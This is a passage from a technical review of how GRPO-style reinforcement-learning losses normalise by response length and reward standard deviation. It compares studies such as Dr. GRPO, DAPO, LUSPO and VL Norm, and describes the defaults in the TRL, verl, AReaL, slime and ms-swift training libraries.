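The team then ran the complete recipe for 16,000 GPU-hours, each time returning one choice to its original setting. Going back to the sample average left the ceiling within 0.02 of those in the other runs, which is the margin of error the team estimated from three repeated runs. The higher ceiling seen earlier with the prompt average had therefore either faded in the full recipe or been mostly noise. The team classed loss aggregation as a choice that mainly affects efficiency. By contrast, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the shorter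 runs.

Their setup may also have limited the damage a length bias could do. They cut off the model's reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens and told it to answer, so responses could not keep growing, whichever rule was used. The model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, so this was not R1-Zero-like training.

### Changing the standard deviation

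In the shorter runs, Khatri and colleagues compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation, and not dividing at all, as Dr. GRPO does. All three performed similarly. They chose the batch-wide version as marginally better and, in the longer runs, compared it only with the group version. The difference between the two versions' performance ceilings was again within the margin of error.

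The batch-wide version divides every advantage in a batch by the same number. This changes the overall size of the update, but easy and hard questions keep the same relative weight as without division. Like Dr. GRPO, it therefore removes the difficulty bias.

Zihe Liu and colleagues subtracted the group mean from each reward and then divided by the standard deviation of either the group or the batch. Using the batch's standard deviation worked clearly better on base models of both sizes. They attributed this to smaller updates, but the change in the relative weight of questions, which is one of the critique's concerns, could also have contributed.

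Their experiment on removing the standard deviation altogether is less informative about difficulty bias, because it started from a version that took both the mean and the standard deviation from the whole batch. Dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number cannot favour some questions over others. Removing the division made training more stable and more effective on easy data, and made little difference on hard data. The division did harm on easy data because most answers soon earn the same reward, which shrinks the standard deviation and makes the updates too large. If 95% of the answers in a batch are correct, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the advantages by 4.6, compared with 2 when half are correct.

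The same team combined the group mean and batch-wide standard deviation with the prompt average in a recipe called Lite PPO. On the base models, it outperformed both GRPO and DAPO, which on the smaller model peaked and then quickly collapsed. Lite PPO computes the same advantage as Dr. GRPO, up to a factor shared by the whole batch, and uses DAPO's divisor. It also omits several of DAPO's other techniques, so its lead over DAPO does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

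For agent tasks, in which a model acts over several steps, *RAGEN-2* (2026) adds a theoretical argument for dropping the division. It proves that dividing by the group's standard deviation raises the minimum noise in a question's gradient estimate in inverse proportion to the variance of its rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and 0.09 at 10%, so the minimum is 2.8 times as high for the harder question, other things being equal. The division enlarges the useful signal by the same factor, so the estimate for that question is no less reliable than before, but questions with noisy estimates take up more of the batch's update.

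### Removing the division by length

Length bias could also distort research on what models learn from their mistakes. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models on only the correct answers in each batch, or only the wrong ones. Training on wrong answers alone nearly matched ordinary training and often carried over better to other subjects. But GRPO's length bias favours longer responses when training on wrong answers and shorter ones when training on correct answers, so the loss formula alone could make the results differ.

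To check, Mu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the unbiased loss that Zichen Liu's team proposed. This tests Dr. GRPO's length correction itself, although they do not state whether they also removed the standard deviation. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. The table shows each model's accuracy with long responses allowed and how many points it lost under an 8,192-token limit.

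| Loss | Trained on | AIME 2024 | Lost under limit | AMC 2023 | Lost under limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Wrong answers | 34.95 | 5.26 | 68.77 | 4.76 |
| GRPO | Correct answers | 34.01 | 3.75 | 69.48 | 2.41 |
| Unbiased | Wrong answers | 33.18 | 4.90 | 68.34 | 4.24 |
| Unbiased | Correct answers | 33.65 | 3.70 | 68.73 | 2.56 |

The limit hurt the model trained on wrong answers more with either loss. With the unbiased loss, the difference between the two models shrank by about a fifth on AIME and by more than a quarter on AMC, so length bias may explain part of it but probably not most. Mu and colleagues concluded that their findings held, which is fair for the effect of the limit. But the order of the two models reversed on AIME, and the team did not repeat its tests on other subjects with the unbiased loss.

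All four unrestricted scores were 0.4 to 1.8 points lower with the unbiased loss. The largest drop exceeds the evaluation noise the team measured on a similar model, where averages over 64 attempts at AIME differed by up to 0.8 points. Scores would also vary between repeated training runs, so this is weak evidence that the correction reduces accuracy.

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Fanfan Liu, Youyang Yin and colleagues (2026) argued that the length bias matters little in GRPO because the effects of correct and wrong answers roughly balance. Their experiments concern Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant that computes one probability ratio for a whole response and clips the response as a unit. They did not test their claim about GRPO by removing its length division.

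When GSPO clips a response, it drops all of the response's tokens from the update. With the looser upper limit that DAPO introduced, this happens more often to wrong answers, so correct answers dominate the update. Dividing by length then mainly favours short correct answers, and responses shrink. When one comparison on a vision-language model changed only the loss function, responses grew longer under GRPO and became much shorter under GSPO.

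The team's method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. Apart from a constant factor, this is Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor applied to GSPO, but it keeps the division by the group's standard deviation. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 41.3%, and average response length rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.6%, and responses grew from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens. The gains may come from better updates or from longer reasoning, and the comparison does not separate these two explanations.

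### The noise cost of a fixed divisor

To measure how much noise long responses add to an update, He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B and compared each answer's gradient with the average. The squared deviation grew roughly in proportion to length. Assuming that it does so in general, they calculated the noise in an update relative to its size. For $G$ responses of lengths $L_1, \dots, L_G$, and leaving out a factor common to all the rules, it is

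$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{L_i}\right)^{-1/2} \text{ for the sample average}, \qquad \frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G} L_i} \text{ for the prompt average and the fixed divisor}$$

For four answers of 100, 200, 400 and 1,300 tokens, the noise in the update comes to 7.4 with GRPO and 11.2 with the fixed divisor, so the second is about 50% noisier. When all the answers have the same length, the two updates are equally noisy.

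VL Norm, proposed by He and colleagues, weights each response's summed gradient in proportion to $L_i^{-\alpha}$ and makes the weights in a group add up to a constant. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the fixed divisor, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the least noise. He and colleagues describe the method as unbiased for any $\alpha$, but their proof assumes that a response's expected gradient does not depend on its length. That assumption fails when wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 then reduces noise but brings back the length bias, because at $\alpha = 1$ the relative weights within a group are exactly those of the sample average.

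The trade may be worthwhile. On Countdown with a 3-billion-parameter model, DAPO reached 86.6% accuracy after 1,000 steps. With VL Norm in place of its divisor, it reached the same accuracy after 375 steps and finished 4.6 points higher. The divisor replaced here was the prompt average, which the VL Norm paper calculates is as noisy as the fixed divisor.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement is clearest for the choice between the sample average and the prompt average.

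| Study | Starting model | Response limit in tokens | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B, base | 20,480 | Prompt average, by one point |
| Zihe Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, base | 8,192 | Prompt average |
| Zihe Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, aligned | 8,192 | Sample average in most runs |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 2,048 | Prompt average at its peak, mixed at the end |
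| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 8,192 | Mixed at its peak, sample average at the end |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8B, fine-tuned on reasoning | 14,336 | Prompt average in short runs, similar ceilings in long ones |

Prior training is one plausible explanation. The prompt average mostly did better on base models, and the sample average on models that had already been post-trained. Qwen3-1.7B had probably been post-trained, since Alibaba adds "Base" to the names of its Qwen3 base models. The short runs by Khatri and colleagues do not fit this pattern, because the prompt average did better even though their model had already been trained on reasoning examples.

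The response limit alone does not explain the split, since Zihe Liu's team found opposite results for base and aligned models at the same limit. The lengths models actually produce may matter more. Noise is worse when lengths vary widely, and sign-length coupling is worse when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. Penalties and forced stops reduce both the variation and the gap. Data difficulty also affects the standard deviation, because easy problems soon produce nearly uniform rewards.

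The balance between correct and wrong answers could also reconcile LUSPO with the critique's experiment, in which the correction made responses shorter. Removing the length division should shorten responses when wrong answers dominate the updates and lengthen them when correct answers do, as Fanfan Liu's team argues happens in GSPO. Testing this would require changing only the length division and reporting the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately, which none of these studies did.

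## What training libraries and published recipes adopted

Most teams that train models with GRPO take the loss function from an open library, so a library's defaults probably affect more training runs than any paper's recommendation. Several libraries no longer divide each response's loss by its length, but they mostly use a token average instead of Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor, and they usually still divide advantages by a standard deviation. Users have to turn on full Dr. GRPO themselves.

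The table shows the GRPO defaults in three libraries. TRL's defaults come from Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, verl's from its own *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* (2025), and AReaL's from *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*, a January 2026 guide by Zeng, Fu and colleagues.

| Library | Loss aggregation | Standard deviation | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Token average | Group | Optional |
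| verl | Token average | Group | Optional |
| AReaL | No division by response length | Batch | Length change by default, the rest optional |

### TRL

TRL was one of the five codebases in which Liu's team found the length division. In its documentation for TRL's GRPO trainer, Hugging Face now cites their paper as the reason for not dividing by response length. Hugging Face still offers the original rule as `loss_type="grpo"` but labels it "Not recommended due to length bias". The default is `loss_type="dapo"`.

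To use Dr. GRPO in Hugging Face's library, a user has to set `loss_type="dr_grpo"`, which divides the loss by the maximum response length, and `scale_rewards=False`, which turns off division by the standard deviation. Hugging Face also cites Liu's paper on the difficulty bias, but its library still divides by the group's standard deviation by default. It warns that without this division, the size of an update depends on the scale of the rewards and the make-up of the batch. Users can also set `scale_rewards="batch"` to divide by the whole batch's standard deviation, as in Lite PPO.

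Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists settings for reproducing published work, includes only one of Dr. GRPO's two changes. Its entry for Liu's paper has the fixed divisor, groups of eight and a limit of 3,000 tokens, but omits `scale_rewards=False`, so TRL still divides by the group's standard deviation by default. Anyone who copies these settings and reports a result for "Dr. GRPO" has tested only the change to length normalization.

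By default, TRL also leaves out the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Hugging Face says this follows the practice of Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and Liu's team.

### Two meanings of "DAPO loss"

The DAPO paper's formula averages over prompts. Hugging Face prints the same formula but describes the `"dapo"` setting as dividing by all the tokens in the batch, which is a token average. *Loss Types*, in the ms-swift library's documentation, also defines the DAPO loss as a token average across every process in the training run.

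DAPO's published formula has a length bias between questions in the same batch, which the version in these libraries avoids by weighting every token in the batch equally.

Within a batch, the token average gives tokens the same relative weights as Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor. Only the overall size of the update differs. For $N$ responses with $T$ tokens in total and a fixed divisor $L$, the ratio of the two is

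$$\frac{1/T}{1/(NL)} = \frac{L}{T/N}$$

which is the divisor over the average response length. With a divisor of 3,000 and an average response of 500 tokens, the token average makes updates six times as large. If responses grow to 1,500 tokens, it makes them only twice as large. TRL's default optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels gradual changes in the size of gradients, so this difference probably matters little. On length, then, TRL's default is closer to Dr. GRPO than to the DAPO paper. The larger remaining difference is the standard deviation.

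The shared name has already caused confusion. In *Fix DAPO token-level loss to use prompt-level aggregation*, TRL contributor matdou (2026) correctly pointed out that the library's `"dapo"` loss departs from the paper. However, the proposed code averages the loss over the tokens within each response and then across responses. This is the sample average, and matdou noted that it follows the pattern of TRL's existing `"grpo"` loss. The change would restore the length bias that both DAPO and Dr. GRPO were designed to remove.

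PyTorch's TorchRL uses the name `prompt_mean` for a rule that also averages within each response first. Two libraries can therefore compute different losses from a "prompt" average, so readers can't tell which rule a paper used if it reports only the name of its loss.

### verl, and how batching changes the loss

Liu's team had faulted verl as well. Its GRPO guide, last updated at the end of May 2025, about ten weeks after the critique, lists three changes that turn GRPO into Dr. GRPO:

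- `loss_agg_mode` becomes `"seq-mean-token-sum-norm"`, which removes the division by response length.
- `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` becomes `False`, which removes the division by the standard deviation.
- `use_kl_loss` becomes `False`, which removes the penalty for drift from a reference model.

verl uses `"token-mean"` aggregation by default and in all of its GRPO example scripts. Its developers justify this choice by saying that the original sample average may be unstable when models reason at length, and they do not credit Liu's paper for it. When summarising the critique, they attribute longer wrong answers to the way GRPO normalises rewards within a group, whereas Liu's team attributed them to a separate step, the division by response length.

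The divisor in verl's code is meant to be fixed, but it can vary. The function sums the token losses in each response, averages these sums over the batch, and divides by a scale factor. If the user doesn't set this factor, the code uses the width of the array that holds the responses. Responses differ in length, so training code pads the shorter ones to fit into a rectangular array. The divisor is constant if every array is as wide as the maximum response length. But if the code pads only to the longest response present, the divisor varies between arrays, and a token in an array 1,500 wide gets twice the weight of a token in one 3,000 wide. The developers therefore advise setting a constant to keep the normalisation consistent throughout training.

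This can matter within a single update too. A large batch rarely fits in GPU memory, so training code splits it into micro-batches, often spread over several processors, and adds up their gradients. A token average is correct only if every micro-batch uses the token count of the whole batch. verl stops with an error if training runs on several processors without that count.

The DAPO loss in Liger, a library of optimised training code that TRL can use, gave too much weight to tokens in shorter micro-batches, as a Liger contributor explained when proposing a fix. Suppose one micro-batch has 1,000 tokens and another has 4,000. Averaging each separately and then averaging the two results gives each token in the first a weight of 1/2,000 and each token in the second a weight of 1/8,000, when both should get 1/5,000. This length bias does not appear in any published formula.

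TRL's `"bnpo"` setting becomes the original GRPO loss when each device processes only one response at a time. The setting divides by the number of tokens in each device's local batch. With one response, that number is the response's own length, so the result is the sample average, as Hugging Face acknowledges. Processing one response per device is a common way to save memory, and Hugging Face lists that batch size for reproducing Liu's paper.

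matdou's proposal ran into a related difficulty. An automated reviewer found that the new code in one of the affected trainers no longer accounted for gradient accumulation. Its gradients would have been too large by a factor equal to the number of accumulated micro-batches.

These details complicate experiments comparing loss rules. Two teams can use the same rule but weight tokens differently because they split their batches differently. In a small comparison, where the rule's effect may be a point or less, such differences could account for part of the result.

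### AReaL, slime and ms-swift

AReaL has changed its defaults the most. Its GRPO formula doesn't divide by response length, which Zeng and colleagues say is consistent with Dr. GRPO's recommendations. They kept the batch's standard deviation in the formula "for backward compatibility", but acknowledge that removing it might improve performance. They also say that using it had been their standard practice in applications from StarCraft to language models.

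In the AReaL guide, GRPO uses the batch's standard deviation in the list of settings but the group's in the formula. Using the group's standard deviation would keep the difficulty bias. Users who want Dr. GRPO have to subtract the group mean and turn off scaling by the standard deviation.

The training library slime has kept GRPO's sample average as its default. Users could already replace it with a custom function, and the library included an example for Dr. GRPO. A proposed change would add a single setting with four choices, named after the categories Khatri and colleagues used: sample average, prompt average, token average and a constant divisor. The proposal credits the constant divisor to Dr. GRPO and leaves the default unchanged.

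According to an earlier proposal to slime, the custom function was not enough. Although Dr. GRPO's length correction is a one-line change to the formula, a slime user had to retrieve the divisor from global settings and rewrite the code that splits long responses across processors, and the result still failed with one of the data layouts. Providing an option that works reliably may therefore increase adoption more than publishing a formula.

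ms-swift lets users choose between the sample average and token-based rules. Its guide to *DAPO* attributes the length bias to GRPO's averaging within each response and recommends DAPO's token-level normalisation instead. The critique's influence is hard to measure from code alone because DAPO identified much the same weakness four days earlier, and a library that drops the length division may have followed either paper or both.

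### Recipes that changed or kept the divisions

Some recipes use a constant divisor. According to a contributor to slime, DeepSWE, an open software-engineering agent, divides the loss by a constant such as the maximum context length. In its *Algorithm Design* section, AsyncWebRL applies the same idea to agents that browse the web in several steps. The usual loss divides each attempt by its number of steps, so a step in a failed 30-step attempt gets a third of the weight of a step in a failed 10-step attempt. AsyncWebRL instead divides by a constant of 10, the maximum number of steps in its easy tasks, and presents this as its main algorithmic contribution. The change removes a bias towards long failed attempts, with length measured in steps rather than tokens.

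MiniMax-M1's loss, CISPO, changes how clipping works. Hugging Face's implementation averages the loss over all tokens, so, like Dr. GRPO, it does not divide by each response's length.

Alibaba's Qwen team, on the other hand, kept the division by length in two later methods. One is Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO), which replaces GRPO's abrupt clipping with a gradual reduction in weight. Hugging Face's formula for it averages within each response, exactly as GRPO does. The other is GSPO, whose probability ratio for a response is

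$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

GSPO's exponent averages the change in log-probability over the tokens so that long responses do not produce extreme ratios. This averaging also puts a factor of $1/|o_i|$ into the gradient, so length division is part of GSPO's design. verl's GSPO code always uses the sample average, even if the user has selected another rule. TRL includes LUSPO, which multiplies GSPO's loss by response length, as a separate option.

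Another reason to keep the standard deviation, unrelated to difficulty, is that it helps balance multiple rewards. Many recipes combine rewards, for example for correctness, format and brevity, and one that varies much more than the others dominates the sum. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which both TRL and verl implement, subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides the result by that reward's standard deviation before adding the rewards together. verl's developers say this is meant to keep a dominant reward from drowning out weaker ones. Dr. GRPO offers no substitute for the division, so developers who drop it have to balance the rewards by hand.

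Separate normalisation does not always help, though. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four versions of a similar method for a search agent with five rewards. None of the four versions beat a single combined reward. According to Verma, this was because the rewards tended to rise and fall together, so normalising them separately produced updates that partly cancelled. Verma did not test removing the standard deviation in these runs.

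### Teaching texts

Dr. GRPO also appears in teaching material, where the explanations are less reliable than the formula. Verma's guide lists it with DAPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out in a "variant toolbox", as a fix for responses that grow longer while accuracy stays flat and for updates dominated by the easiest questions. Verma advises starting with plain GRPO and changing it only if a problem appears. In the guide's reference run, GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 81.7% to 94.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, within 100 steps.

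Verma overstates the difficulty bias in saying that GRPO emphasizes nearly decided questions most and contested ones very little. GRPO still takes its largest steps on evenly split questions.

In a later chapter, Verma gives advice that conflicts with the critique. For the same symptom of growing length and flat accuracy, the chapter recommends averaging the loss within each response first, and says this removes the bias that Dr. GRPO was built to fix. But this is the sample average, the rule that Liu's team blamed, so following the advice could make the problem worse. Verma is right that long responses have more total weight under a token average, which is the source of sign-length coupling. But Verma also argues that a token average spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer thinly over its tokens, when in fact the sample average does this.

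RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, on implementing reinforcement learning, starts from the policy gradient rather than correcting GRPO. Its basic code example adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, multiplies the sum by the advantage and averages over responses. Dr. GRPO combines token losses in the same way, apart from a constant. When the lecture turns to GRPO, it keeps the standard deviation in the advantage.
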